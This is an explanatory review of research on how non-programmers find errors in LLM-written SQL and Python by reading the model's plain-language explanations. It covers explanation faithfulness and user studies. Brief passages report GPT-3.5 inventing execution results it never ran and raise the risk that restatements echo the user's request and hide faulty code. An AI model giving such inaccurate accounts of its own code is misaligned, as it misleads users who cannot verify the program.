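# How non-experts correct AI-written code by reviewing explanations and giving feedback

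## How the review loop works and whom it is for

Large language models can write programs from requests in ordinary language, but many people who make these requests cannot read the resulting code. The review loop lets them check a program without having to look at the code. The model explains the program in plain words, the user judges the explanation and says what is wrong with it, and the model revises the program and explains it again.

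*INTELLIEXPLAIN* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants to know how many different left-handed winners took part in the WTA Championships, a tennis tournament. The model writes a query in SQL, the usual language for getting information out of a database, and then restates the query in English. The restatement describes left-handed winners whose opponents were not left-handed, a condition the user never asked for. The error comes from `AND loser_hand != 'L'` at the end of the query, which a person who has never seen SQL is unlikely to spot. The same person can easily compare the restatement with the original question and tell the model to leave the opponents out.

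### The five steps

IntelliExplain, the system Yan and colleagues built around this idea, translates ordinary questions into SQL queries (a task called text-to-SQL) and writes short functions in Python, a general-purpose programming language. An SQL query names a table, the columns to fetch from it and any conditions. For example, `SELECT grade FROM Highschooler` returns the grade of every pupil in the Highschooler table. In the main study, the system used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo.

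1. The user asks a question and supplies the context that the model needs. For a database question this means the layout of the tables and a few sample rows. For a Python task it means test cases.
2. The model writes a first version of the code. IntelliExplain also runs the code and displays the execution results, which are simply whatever the program returned.
3. The model explains the code. An SQL query gets a restated question, as in the tennis case, and a Python function gets a concise description of its purpose and main steps.
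4. The user judges the explanation and decides whether the code is right. A user who finds an error writes corrective feedback, a message that says what is wrong or how to fix it.
5. The model revises the code, working from the old code, its explanation and the feedback.

A test case pairs an input with the output that a correct program must give. For a function that rounds a number to the nearest multiple of another, one test case might pair the inputs 47 and 10 with the output 50. If the program returns 40, the user knows that something is wrong but not what it is.

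Test cases also help determine the success rate, the share of tasks that end with a program producing the expected results. A Python function succeeds if it passes all its test cases, and an SQL query succeeds if it returns the same results as a correct reference query. Because the success rate is based only on results, it slightly overstates how many programs are correct. For example, the faulty tennis query still counts any left-handed winner who beat at least one opponent who was not left-handed. If every left-handed winner at the tournament did so, the query returns the right number and passes.

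Steps 3 to 5 repeat "until the user cannot find more errors in the explanation", as Yan and colleagues put it. They add that a user may also choose to end the conversation. According to their project page, *IntelliExplain* (2024), revisions continue until the user is satisfied with the explanations. In the experiments, participants pressed "Complete" when they believed the code was correct. They could press "Skip" if they did not understand the question or had given up on the model after several attempts. They had five minutes per question.

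This rule depends on what one person can find in a text about the code, not on whether the code is correct, so the user can end the loop by approving a program that is still wrong. This is called premature acceptance, and the risk of it differs between the two tasks. Python participants had test cases with expected outputs on the screen, so they could see when the code failed. SQL participants saw what the query returned but had no correct answer to compare it with, so they relied mostly on the restated question.

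### The users, and why they cannot read the code

A non-expert user wants working code but has little or no training in reading or debugging it. Yan and colleagues separate novices, who are new to programming and have written little code, from end-user programmers, who may have no formal training but write scripts or automate tasks to support other work. In *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, Feldman and Anderson (2024) describe end-user programmers such as a consultant who computes statistics, a scientist who connects a laboratory instrument and a restaurant manager who customises a reservation system. They sort these workers by what they can do with code. "Code writers" produce programs independently, "code adaptors" can understand and alter existing ones, and "code runners" have only learned to run what somebody else wrote. Other non-expert users have no programming background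 at all.

The categories overlap, even within a single experiment. Of the 20 undergraduates who completed the studies by Yan and colleagues, 18 had no experience with databases or SQL, while 19 had taken an introductory Python course. Most were therefore outsiders in the SQL task and novices in the Python task, so any difference between the results may come from their schooling as much as from the languages.

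An experiment that Feldman and Anderson ran in late 2023 shows fairly clearly what happens when people without training see raw code. They gave 67 undergraduates with no programming experience four beginners' tasks, each presented as sample inputs and outputs. The students described each task in words to Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, then saw the generated code and its test results and could try again as often as they liked. On average, they solved 1.4 of the four tasks. Students who had taken one programming course had solved 2.6 in an earlier study with the same model and largely the same procedure. The non-programmers were persistent. They submitted more attempts per task than the students who had taken a course (3.5 against 2.75), and one of them sent 90 prompts and solved two tasks.

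About a quarter of the beginners in the earlier study looked at the generated code before the test results, and a few could name the Python features they did not recognise. The non-programmers rarely mentioned the code at all. When an error message appeared, some had no idea what had failed, and one wrote that they wished the tool could describe why the code had not produced the desired output, which is what step 3 of the review loop does. Prompts were also an obstacle, since 28 of the 67 reported trouble wording them, and the beginners had the advantage of knowing the vocabulary. The scores also come from an old model, and a current one would probably solve more of these tasks at the first attempt. But when its code is wrong, a user who cannot read Python can only, as Feldman and Anderson put it, discard the program and start over.

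The number of people in this position is uncertain because the recent counts come from companies with an interest in the answer. All About Cookies' *New Study Reveals Americans are Falling Behind with AI* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults. Of these, 57% had heard of "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI tool and letting it write the code, and 13% had tried it. Base44, which sells app-building software, was a partner in the survey, and the figures do not separate people who can program from those who cannot.

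A survey by the automation company Zapier does make that separation, but for a different population. According to Zapier's *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming*, about a third of some 800 US employees who had already built or deployed tools with AI coding apps had neither taken college courses in programming nor worked as developers. (Tudino (2026), in *You don’t have to be a developer to benefit from vibe coding*, dates the survey to 2026.) This is a share of builders, not of all employees, so multiplying it by the 13% would not give the number of non-programmers who write software. Among those without a formal background, 41% had made tools for data analysis or visualisation, which is close to the text-to-SQL setting, and 56% were making something that customers or the public would see, so errors these builders miss reach other people. Many builders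 may not be looking for errors. According to Sostav's *Вайбкодинг заменил разработчиков для 80% предпринимателей и руководителей* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press, almost a third of vibe coders do not check the quality and security of their code.

### Misunderstood requests and faulty implementations

A program can be wrong because the model misunderstood the request or because it implemented the request badly. Yan and colleagues traced a substantial portion of the SQL errors in their first study to misunderstood concepts, which is why they chose the restated question as an explanation. One of their questions asked for the number of countries where Spanish is the predominantly spoken language, but the model looked for official languages. A participant objected that "official languages are not necessarily predominant", which takes some general knowledge but no knowledge of SQL.

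Implementation errors are harder for users to spot. In one query, IntelliExplain joined two tables on the wrong keys, so it matched their rows through the wrong column. A restated question can look correct despite such an error, because the error is in the query and not in the question. Python explanations describe more of the implementation. One task asked for the last digit of the result when the factorial of *b* is divided by the factorial of *a* (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *a*). The model's program took the last digit of each factorial first and then worked with those two digits. The description stated this, and a participant could use arithmetic, without needing any Python, to reply that the program should divide first and take the last digit afterwards.

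Reviewers can miss some faults even when the description of the method is accurate. Yan and colleagues illustrate their format with a program that checks whether a number is not prime. It tries every divisor from 2 up to the square root and reports that the number is prime if none divides it evenly. For the number 1, there are no divisors to try, so the program wrongly reports that it is prime. The printed description gives the method correctly, so a reader would have to think of the number 1 unprompted to object.

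A user without technical knowledge can therefore recognise a misunderstanding if the explanation mentions it and the user knows what they wanted. They can spot an implementation error only if the explanation describes the method in terms they can follow, or if a test case fails. The two kinds of error are sometimes hard to tell apart. For example, when asked for the *k*th element of an array (an ordered list of values), the model once sorted the array first and returned the *k*th smallest. Nobody can tell from outside whether it misread the request or just added a needless step, but the user can object in either case because the description includes the word "sorts".

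### From multiple choice to free-form feedback

Systems let users correct queries through conversation before chat models existed. Several earlier database interfaces relied on users to read and revise the generated SQL, but Gur, Yavuz and colleagues (2018) argued in *DialSQL* that people who do not know SQL cannot do this. Their system guessed which part of a query was wrong and asked the user a multiple-choice question about it. In their example, the user asks which countries joined NATO before 2004, and the first query counts the countries that joined in 2004. The system asks whether the user wants a total; the user says no and picks "all the results" from a list. A similar exchange changes "is 2004" to "is before 2004". The system issues the query once it predicts that no error remains. On 100 questions, real users raised the share of correct queries from 58% to 65%, while a simulated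 user, who always answered in line with the correct query, raised it to 75%.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing*, simplified the questions to yes or no. Their system, MISP, built a query piece by piece and asked the user only about pieces that the parser, the program translating the user's question, was uncertain about. The session ended when the parser finished the query. This saves the user a lot of work, but the system never asks about errors that the parser makes with confidence.

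Real users again gained less than simulated ones, and here Yao and colleagues looked into the reason. With the strongest of their parsers, 83% of queries were correct without any interaction, 83.7% with real users and 92% in simulation. The evaluators, graduate students with rudimentary SQL, said that they sometimes had trouble working out what the prepared test questions meant. When they could inspect the table contents and the correct query beforehand, the figure rose to 90.7%. Part of the shortfall thus came from asking people to defend an intention that was not theirs. The participants in the IntelliExplain studies also worked on questions from existing collections, so the same handicap may weigh on their results. (It is also possible that seeing the correct query helped the evaluators by more than clarifying the question, a risk that Yao and colleagues acknowledge.)

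In both systems, the user could respond only to what the software raised. Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, instead explained the whole query in numbered steps of plain English and let the user say anything about it. Ten crowd workers with no SQL knowledge wrote the feedback for their dataset, SPLASH, which holds 9,314 pairs of questions and feedback. In one example, the question is about locations with the word "film" in their names, the query returns addresses, and the worker writes: "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". People using such feedback to correct queries had an estimated accuracy of 81.5%, compared with 25.1% for the best model at the time. Elgohary, Meek and colleagues (2021), in *NL-EDIT*, trained a model to translate feedback into a list of edits to the query. It fully corrected 41.17% of the queries after a single message.

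These figures are not directly comparable with those for IntelliExplain, because the faulty queries in SPLASH came from a much weaker code generator. Chat models changed how these systems are built as well as how accurate they are. In IntelliExplain, Yan and colleagues use one general model to write, explain and revise the code, with a handful of worked examples in the prompt for each step. NL-EDIT needed thousands of annotated corrections and worked only for SQL. IntelliExplain users can also continue for as many rounds as they want, whereas SPLASH and NL-EDIT allowed one correction, and DialSQL and MISP determined automatically when a query was finished.

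## What a model's explanation of its code reveals and hides

A user who cannot read code can object only to what the explanation mentions. The explanation may describe the program wrongly, or describe it correctly but leave out the faulty part. In the IntelliExplain experiments, such omissions were much more common than wrong descriptions.

### Three ways to explain a program

The simplest method is to ask the model to explain its code. The model usually responds with a line-by-line account in technical language, which covers most of the program but suits readers who already know some programming.

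Some participants in Yan and colleagues' study used plain GPT-3.5 instead of IntelliExplain. They saw the code and could ask about it however they liked. Over 85% asked for a full explanation, and many then had to ask what the technical terms in it meant. In an illustration from the paper, a user asks about JOIN, the SQL operation that combines two tables. The model replies that JOIN "combines the VOTES table with the AREA_CODE_STATE table" where the states match. The user then asks how the tables are combined, and the conversation goes on for nine more turns.

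About a third of these users asked the model what the code would return for a given input. The plain interface had no panel with execution results, so they had no other way to see what the program did. GPT-3.5 predicted the results without running the code, and some of them were made up. This is arguably worse than having no results, because a non-expert who cannot judge the code will rely on its output.

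Later models still made many such mistakes. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 to predict the output of short Python programs. When GPT-4o had to answer directly, it was right for 71% of the simpler programs and 65% of the more realistic ones. IntelliExplain avoids the problem by running the code.

Technical language also remains an obstacle, even for professionals. *Useful but Unwieldy* (2026) reports on software engineers who read the step-by-step reasoning that coding agents display as they work. Some complained of unfamiliar jargon, and one found the messages too complex to relate to anything they knew. The paper attributes this to a mismatch with the user's expertise.

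IntelliExplain uses shorter explanations, with a different prompt for each language. For SQL, it prompts the model to translate the query into a question that is consistent with the query and similar in style to the user's original question. The prompt includes 13 worked examples, which Yan and colleagues wrote by hand to cover a broad range of SQL keywords. Each contains a query, an original question and a restated question. The prompt ends with the new query and the user's question. For example, when the user's question is about the most frequent status of bookings, the query counts the bookings under each status code and returns the code with the highest count. The restatement is "Which status code appears most often in bookings?"

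The prompt includes the user's question because Yan and colleagues found that errors are easier to identify when the restated question has a similar structure to the user's. A restatement can expose a wrong column, an extra condition or a wrong ranking, because these all have counterparts in ordinary questions. It leaves out the mechanics of the query, such as joins.

Restated questions worked less well for longer programs, where the model may understand the request but still get the logic wrong. For Python, Yan and colleagues therefore ask for a description that is "accurate, concise, and easily understood by non-programmers". They picked eight programs at random and wrote a description of each as examples. The Python prompt contains the program but not the user's question.

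### Correct explanations that leave out the error

Yan and colleagues judge explanations by two standards, preciseness and discriminativeness. A precise explanation correctly describes what the code does. A discriminative explanation lets a reader find an error in the code from the explanation alone.

The study used ten SQL questions and ten Python questions for which GPT-3.5's first program was wrong, so every first explanation had an error to expose. All 20 explanations were precise. However, only five of the ten SQL explanations and seven of the ten Python explanations were discriminative. A separate check of 30 cases per task gave similar results: among the precise explanations, 51.7% for SQL and 66.7% for Python let a reader find the error. (One of the 30 SQL explanations was inconsistent with its query, so 51.7% corresponds to 15 out of 29.)

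These figures imply a limit on what even a perfect reader could achieve, and real users also overlook some of the errors that explanations expose. For about half of the faulty SQL queries, the first restatement showed no error. A user could still suspect a problem from the execution results, but the explanation would not help them work out what was wrong.

The restatement does help with the query about left-handed tennis winners. A user who compares the restatement with the original question phrase by phrase will find a match for the tournament and the winners, but not for the opponents. This works because the error involves a condition, and conditions are easy to express in an ordinary question.

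In the "*k*th element" task, the error was an unwanted sort. If the array is 7, 3, 9, 1, the third element is 9, but the program sorts the array to 1, 3, 7, 9 and returns 7. A restatement such as "What is the *k*th element of the array?" could easily hide this. The concise description goes through the steps, so it mentions the sort. The output is a less reliable clue, because the second element is 3 both before and after sorting, so a test of only that position would pass.

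A concise description can also hide an error by mentioning a step without its details. Suppose that a shop owner asks for a program that takes 10% off orders of 100 dollars or more, and the model writes this:

```python
def price_to_pay(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The description might read: "This program calculates the price of an order. It compares the total with the discount threshold of 100 dollars, takes 10% off if the order qualifies, and otherwise leaves the price unchanged." All of this is true, but it leaves out that a customer who spends exactly 100 dollars pays the full price. The program uses `>` ("more than") where it should use `>=` ("at least"). A line-by-line explanation would include the check that the total is greater than 100, and the shop owner could object to that without knowing Python.

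A concise description that included "more than 100 dollars" would also expose the error. Two descriptions of the same length can therefore differ in discriminativeness, depending on whether they keep the detail that is wrong. The prompt does not identify that detail for the model.

For restated questions, the line between the two standards is blurry. Suppose a query joins two tables on the wrong columns, but its restatement matches the user's question. One could call the restatement precise, since it gives the query's purpose and only omits the join, or false, since the query does not answer that question. A strict judge might therefore count some of the non-discriminative SQL explanations as imprecise, though the user sees nothing wrong in either case.

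A stricter standard is whether the explanation identifies the fault itself. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes such a test for models that review code. GPT-4o compares a model's written reasons with the known type of bug and its symptoms, and rates each as a match, a mismatch, not mentioned or unclear. The tennis restatement would probably fail this test, because it presents the extra condition as a normal part of the question. It is still discriminative, because the user knows what they asked for and can notice the extra condition.

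### How faithfully newer models explain code

Model-written explanations used to be wrong quite often. In one of the earliest evaluations, Codex's explanations were correct 67.2% of the time, according to *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026). Newer models do better, at least on short programs.

The clearest evidence of this comes from *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made a small change to a program so that it behaved differently, then asked a model to explain the original and the changed version in separate sessions. A human evaluator compared the two explanations, and the model passed if the evaluator could identify the change from them. They tested 150 changes to 50 human-written Python programs, most of them a single function. The November 2023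 version of GPT-4 passed in 49.3% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 85.3%.

| Type of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement removed, repeated or moved | 46% | 76% |
| Arithmetic or logical operator altered | 44% | 88% |
| Constant or parameter altered | 58% | 92% |

The failures took two forms, which fairly closely match the standards that Yan and colleagues use. Some explanations were too general to include the changed detail. In one case, Khatib and colleagues deleted a function's return value. Neither explanation specified what the function returned, so the reader could not notice the deletion.

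Other explanations described what the code seemed meant to do. A function called `get_min` returned the first element of a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest element at the front. Khatib and colleagues changed it to return the last element, but GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. Another program printed customers' wallet balances. The changed version printed the contents of their shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 still described wallet balances.

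GPT-5.2 often did more than describe a change. In more than 48% of the cases it passed, its explanation contained words such as "bug", "incorrect" or "should be". This could spare non-experts from having to find the error by comparing the explanation with their request.

However, the 85.3% probably overstates how well the review loop would work with GPT-5.2. The evaluator had two explanations to compare, whereas a user has one explanation and their own request. The prompt asked only for an explanation in plain English and didn't tell the model to be concise and leave details out. Many of the programs also followed standard algorithms, where an error looks odd. When a model misunderstands a request, it may write normal code for the wrong task. For example, a query for official languages has no visible bug, and only the user knows that they wanted the predominant ones.

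Asking for a second explanation may not help either. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) gives an example of a model blaming a bug on the wrong part of a program. The model gave a similar explanation for a rewritten version that behaved the same way, then confirmed that the wrong explanation applied.

Explanations also get worse as programs become more complex. In another experiment by Khatib and colleagues, which used programs written largely by GPT-4, GPT-4 passed in 76.5% of cases for single functions, 28.4% for programs with several classes (units that bundle data with the functions that use it), and 17.3% when such programs also ran several tasks at once. The researchers did not test GPT-5.2 on these programs, but they expect it to do worse than on single functions, though not as badly as GPT-4.

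Real programs are hard to explain partly because they rely on code defined elsewhere. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) had three models, including GPT-4, each describe 100 functions from real projects, and annotators marked the factual errors in the 300 descriptions. About 35% of the errors were wrong accounts of what the code did, often because the model had misread or ignored a connection to other code. Another 33% were irrelevant or unsupported claims, such as purposes that nobody could verify from the code. Most of the rest were wrong names or data types. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a description was wrong. A non-expert can do without exact names and types, but the first two kinds of error could lead them to approve a bad program or reject a good one.

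There is a similar gap between simple and complex SQL. In *BenchPress* (Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues, 2025), 18 people with varying SQL experience described 30 queries in plain language. Those who could use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT accurately described all the queries from BIRD, a public collection, but only 66.2% of those from Beaver, which comes from company and university databases. People working without a model scored 87.8% on BIRD and 60.1% on Beaver. A tool that supplied table layouts, earlier descriptions and four suggestions per query raised the Beaver score to 86.1%, so some of the errors came from missing context. The study scored only descriptions people wrote with or without a model, so a chatbot alone could be more or less accurate.

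The comparison matters for IntelliExplain because its SQL questions come from Spider, a public collection whose queries are even simpler than BIRD's. Wenz and colleagues found that a Spider query is less than a fifth as long as a Beaver query and uses about 1.5 tables on average, compared with 4.2 for Beaver. The first ten SQL explanations were perfectly precise, but that may not hold for the databases people use at work.

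### The user's question in the prompt

The restated question in IntelliExplain's SQL explanations is useful only if it reflects the query, but the prompt also gives the model the question that the query was supposed to answer. The model could paraphrase that question and overlook an error in the query. The user would then compare their own question with a paraphrase of it and find no difference. This risk is greater if all 13 worked examples contain correct queries, because none of them would show a restatement that departs from the original question.

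An illustration in the May 2024 version of the paper may show this. A user wants the area code in which the most voters voted, but the first query returns a state. After the user's correction, the system restates the new query as "In which area code did the highest number of voters vote?" But the new query sorts the states by number of votes without the keyword `DESC` (descending). SQL sorts in ascending order by default, so the query picks the state with the fewest votes. The paper presents this exchange as a success, and the missing keyword may just be a slip in the figure. If the model wrote both the query and the restatement, it based the restatement on the user's question instead of the code.

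Research on other tasks makes the risk plausible. When Lam and colleagues inserted misleading comments into programs, models' predictions of the output became 13.5 percentage points less accurate on average, although the comments did not change what the programs did. In an example from *Bias in the Loop* (2026), rewording the prompt changed how much weight the model Qwen3 gave to correctness and to efficiency when it compared the same two programs.

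However, IntelliExplain's results suggest that the problem is uncommon. Only one of the 30 SQL explanations in the separate check was inconsistent with its query, even though the prompt included the user's question. The tennis restatement kept the condition on the opponents, which a paraphrase of the question would have dropped. *SQL-Factory* (2025) also cites several studies in which models were more reliable at describing an SQL query than at writing one. But with only 30 cases, the true rate of inconsistency could plausibly be as high as about 17%, and a stricter definition of preciseness might have found more inconsistencies.

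Seeing the request can also bias a model against correct code. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models tend to assume correct code is faulty when they have to judge it against a requirement, explain their verdict and fix the code. They then make unnecessary and incorrect changes. But being asked to fix code encourages a model to look for faults, whereas IntelliExplain's prompt asks only for a translation, so its model may still paraphrase the request.

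Yan and colleagues did not test the SQL prompt without the user's question. The Python prompt has no such question, and more of its explanations were discriminative, but the language and format also differed. Removing the question would still leave other hints about the code's purpose. Khatib and colleagues found that a function name such as `get_min` can mislead a model on its own. To test the question's effect directly, researchers could generate restatements of the same faulty queries with and without the user's question and count the errors each set exposes.

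In another system, *GBV-SQL* (2025), the model first explains in detail what the query does and how it runs. In a separate step, it compares this explanation with the user's question and corrects the query if the two disagree. IntelliExplain could adopt the first step and leave the comparison to the user. The explanation would then be less likely to echo the request, but a mismatch would be harder to spot without the similar wording.

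## How well non-experts find errors by reading explanations

Readers may miss an error in a program even when an explanation accurately describes the faulty step. How often this happens varies widely between studies. Business professionals who read accurate descriptions of data analyses overlooked many serious flaws, while people using two database tools seem to have found and fixed most of the faulty queries they worked on. Much of the difference probably comes from whether readers have something definite to compare the explanation with.

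### Business users judging data analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to list the shortcomings of eight data analyses by Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. None had worked in programming or data science, but all had a degree and used marketing data at work at least once a month. The analyses used 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for a hypothetical TV company.

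For each question, the model wrote code and revised it until it ran without errors. It then described its methods and results in plain language, and the participants saw only this description. Virk and Liu checked every description and corrected any that were inaccurate or incomplete. The survey therefore tested the participants, not the model's ability to explain. It also excluded coding mistakes that a description would not show.

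Virk and Liu took several steps to make people read critically. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. The three best participants would receive a $6 bonus on top of the base pay of $8. Participants also had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before listing any shortcomings.

Even so, the participants found no flaw consistently. For many flaws, only one of the ten noticed the problem, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. Four examples show how much the flaws differed in what finding them required of the reader.

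| Question | Flaw in the analysis | What a reader needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| How much would sales rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200? | It tested only $1,000 | The question itself |
| Which model predicts sales best? | It gave the prediction error as a number that is hard to interpret | Readiness to ask what the number means |
| Which marketing choices would maximise sales? | It treated a competitor's online advertising as something the company could adjust | A sense of what a company controls |
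| Why do sales suddenly peak on certain dates? | It left out holidays | Knowledge of marketing |

A lack of technical knowledge explains only part of the result. About 72% of the flaws that participants identified involved technical content, so these readers could criticise statistical methods to some extent. About 41% required neither technical nor marketing knowledge. (The categories overlap.)

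Participants noticed errors in what the description stated more often than omissions. In one task, the model had to add new variables that would help predict sales. Nobody named a variable that it should have added, although there were good candidates, such as the delayed effect of an advertising campaign. Readers can catch a stated error just by doubting a sentence in front of them, but to catch an omission they have to work out what a good analysis would contain and then check whether it is there.

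Most participants also failed to use knowledge they almost certainly had. They did not object when the analysis of sudden peaks left out seasonal sales, which are routine in marketing. Virk and Liu conclude that people find it hard to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting.

Some criticisms were wrong. The model had used 80% of the data to build its predictions and the other 20% to test them, which is a common split. One participant objected that the test should use the larger share. This would leave less data to learn from and probably make the predictions worse.

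Other participants gave only general impressions. In the task about choosing a prediction model, a marketing associate approved of comparing two models and saw no obvious deficiencies. The description gave the better model's mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales) as about 134 million. The square root of that is about 11,600, so a typical prediction was off by roughly that amount, in whatever unit the sales were in. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large the sales usually are, which the description left out. A chief marketing officer did complain that no data or illustration supported the result.

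The survey has limits besides its size. Every analysis contained at least one flaw, so the results do not show how often these readers would have rejected a sound one. Some of the flaws are debatable. For example, the model searched for the best marketing choices only within the ranges the company had already tried, which none of the ten participants mentioned. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because spending more than before is an obvious strategy. But predictions become less reliable outside the range of the data, and the task specified "reasonable ranges", so a cautious analyst might have done the same. Testing only one price is much harder to defend, and only five of the ten participants noticed it.

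### Separate steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu then tried two remedies in a second survey, with 18 people who met the same criteria. First, they broke the description into separate steps, since readers may overlook a decision in the middle of a paragraph. Second, they added two alternatives to each step, since readers may accept a decision when they cannot think of another. For instance, a step that measured the prediction error in one way would mention two other measures and the drawbacks of each. Every participant judged four analyses with steps alone and four with steps and alternatives, so nine people saw each version of an analysis.

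Separate steps substantially affected how many readers noticed a flaw in only one case, the test of a single price. Eight of nine readers noticed this flaw when the description had separate steps but no alternatives, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Only four of nine noticed it when the description had both.

These numbers are too small to show that the format helped. If it had no effect, a gap as large as the one between eight of nine and five of ten would still occur by chance about one time in seven. This flaw also showed the largest improvement among many, which makes a lucky result more likely. The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the format was not the only change.

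In four of the eight tasks, readers found the most flaws when the explanation included alternatives, but in three others they found more with the steps alone. In those three, the alternatives were technical while the flaws were simple, so the extra text may have distracted readers. Two participants said the alternatives were too technical and too focused on methods.

When seeing alternatives seemed to help readers, the flaws they found had little to do with those alternatives. Knowing that other choices were possible may have made them more critical in general, though Virk and Liu treat this as early evidence. Only some participants recognised that an alternative was better than the model's choice, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained who did.

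### Programmers judging assertions

Training in programming does not remove the problem. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 people who could read Python, about two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. In the shop owner's discount program, for example, `assert price <= total` would raise an error if the customer were charged more than the order total.

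An assertion is correct if it never raises an error when the program has behaved correctly. The example above is correct but incomplete, because it would not raise an error if the program never gave anyone a discount.

Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do, and judged whether a model-written assertion for each function was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no higher when their judgement was right.

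In one task, the function returns the values that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion compared this result with a list that could contain repeats. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1, but the assertion compared it with 1, 1 and raised an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised it was wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

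Participants also spent longer on incorrect assertions that they correctly rejected (123 seconds on average) than on those they wrongly accepted (97 seconds). Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be inclined to accept AI suggestions, and that disproving a statement may take more mental effort than confirming it.

These error rates would also be a problem with a fairly reliable model. Suppose 80 out of 100 assertions are correct and readers judge them as accurately as in the experiment. Readers would reject about 10 of the 20 incorrect assertions but also about 21 of the 80 correct ones, so about two-thirds of their objections would be false alarms.

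Plain-English comments explaining the assertions did not improve overall accuracy, although Kaufman and Murali had expected them to help. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others added a condition, left one out, or did both. Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment, and participants took about 20 seconds longer with them.

Participants were significantly less accurate with comments that left out a condition than with exact comments. Their accuracy with these incomplete comments was 54%, compared with 63% without a comment, although that gap may be due to chance. They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). In the review loop, a concise description that omits an important detail may therefore make the reader more confident in a faulty program.

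The programmers are not directly comparable to non-experts. They could read the assertion itself, so a comment could add less than it would for someone who cannot read code. They also judged a condition about a program rather than an explanation of the whole program. The assertions and comments came from older models, mainly GPT-3.5, but this matters less in an experiment about human judgement. Among the programmers, accuracy did not depend on programming experience or Python skill.

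### Database tools that explain queries step by step

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from text-to-SQL. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, a system that translates each part of a query into a plain sentence. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so it cannot add a step that isn't in the query or paraphrase the user's question by mistake. If a sentence is wrong, the user edits it, and the system regenerates that part of the query.

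SQLucid, a later system, explains queries in the same way but connects the explanation to the data. A user can point at a column name in the explanation to highlight that column in the database, or click on a step to see the result up to that point. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) tested SQLucid on 30 university students. In the paper's illustration, a user asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022. One step of the explanation keeps only the records for January, so she changes it to January to March and adds a step for the year.

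Thirty students, half of whom had never used SQL, worked with SQLucid and two older tools, MISP, which asks users questions, and DIY. All three used the same model to generate queries. DIY explains the query in steps but lets users correct it only through drop-down menus. Of the tasks that students completed, 85% ended with a correct query in SQLucid, 67% in DIY and 56% in MISP. The earlier experiment with STEPS had 24 participants and gave almost the same figures, with 86% for STEPS. Using SQLucid, students who didn't know SQL solved an average of 5.4 of 8 tasks, and experts solved 5.9.

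These figures cover whole tasks, but they allow a rough estimate of how many errors people found. SQLucid's first query was correct in 48% of tasks, so to raise that to 85%, users must have noticed and fixed about seven in ten of the faulty queries. The true share may be lower, because the 85% leaves out tasks that students skipped or did not reach, which were probably harder.

It is less clear that the explanations were responsible. SQLucid and DIY both explain queries in steps, so the difference between them may come from how easily users could fix an error they had already noticed. In a follow-up with eight people, accuracy was 81.6% with plain text explanations and 84.3% when users also had the highlighting and intermediate results. The text and the editing may therefore account for most of SQLucid's accuracy, but there was no version without explanations to compare. *PleaSQLarify* (2026)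 reports that people with varying knowledge of SQL completed 84.4% of tasks with a visual tool for clarifying queries, but this also does not show how well they could spot an error by reading.

A study by some of the same researchers, *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024), found no benefit from explanations. It extended an experiment they had first published in 2023. In the study, 26 people with different levels of SQL experience tried to correct a series of incorrect queries. They corrected 55% when they could only inspect the results and edit the SQL, 56% when they also had DIY's step-by-step explanations, 60% with a diagram of the query, and 53% with the MISP dialogue. None of these differences was statistically significant.

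These results are closer to SQLucid's than they look. Ning and colleagues used only faulty queries, and users fixed 56% of them. SQLucid's users ended with a correct query 85% of the time, but about half of their queries were correct from the start. They fixed roughly 70% of the faulty ones, which is the fair figure to compare with 56%.

Ning and colleagues also measured whether people fixed errors, which requires more than noticing them. In a questionnaire, most participants said DIY helped them identify errors, but half said it did not help them repair errors. DIY's menus let users replace a wrong name but not add a missing clause.

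The researchers counted a task as unaided when the participant ignored the aid on offer, which may also have hidden a benefit for novices. Experts ignored DIY in 47% of cases and novices in only 14%, so experts were overrepresented in the unaided results. The 55% may therefore be higher than novices could have reached alone.

### Confidence and accuracy

Users often feel that an explanation has helped even when their results improve little or not at all. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), participants found Python error messages rewritten by a language model more readable and less demanding than the standard ones, but they did not become reliably better at repairing the code. After reading a message, the user still has to connect it to the program and work out what to change.

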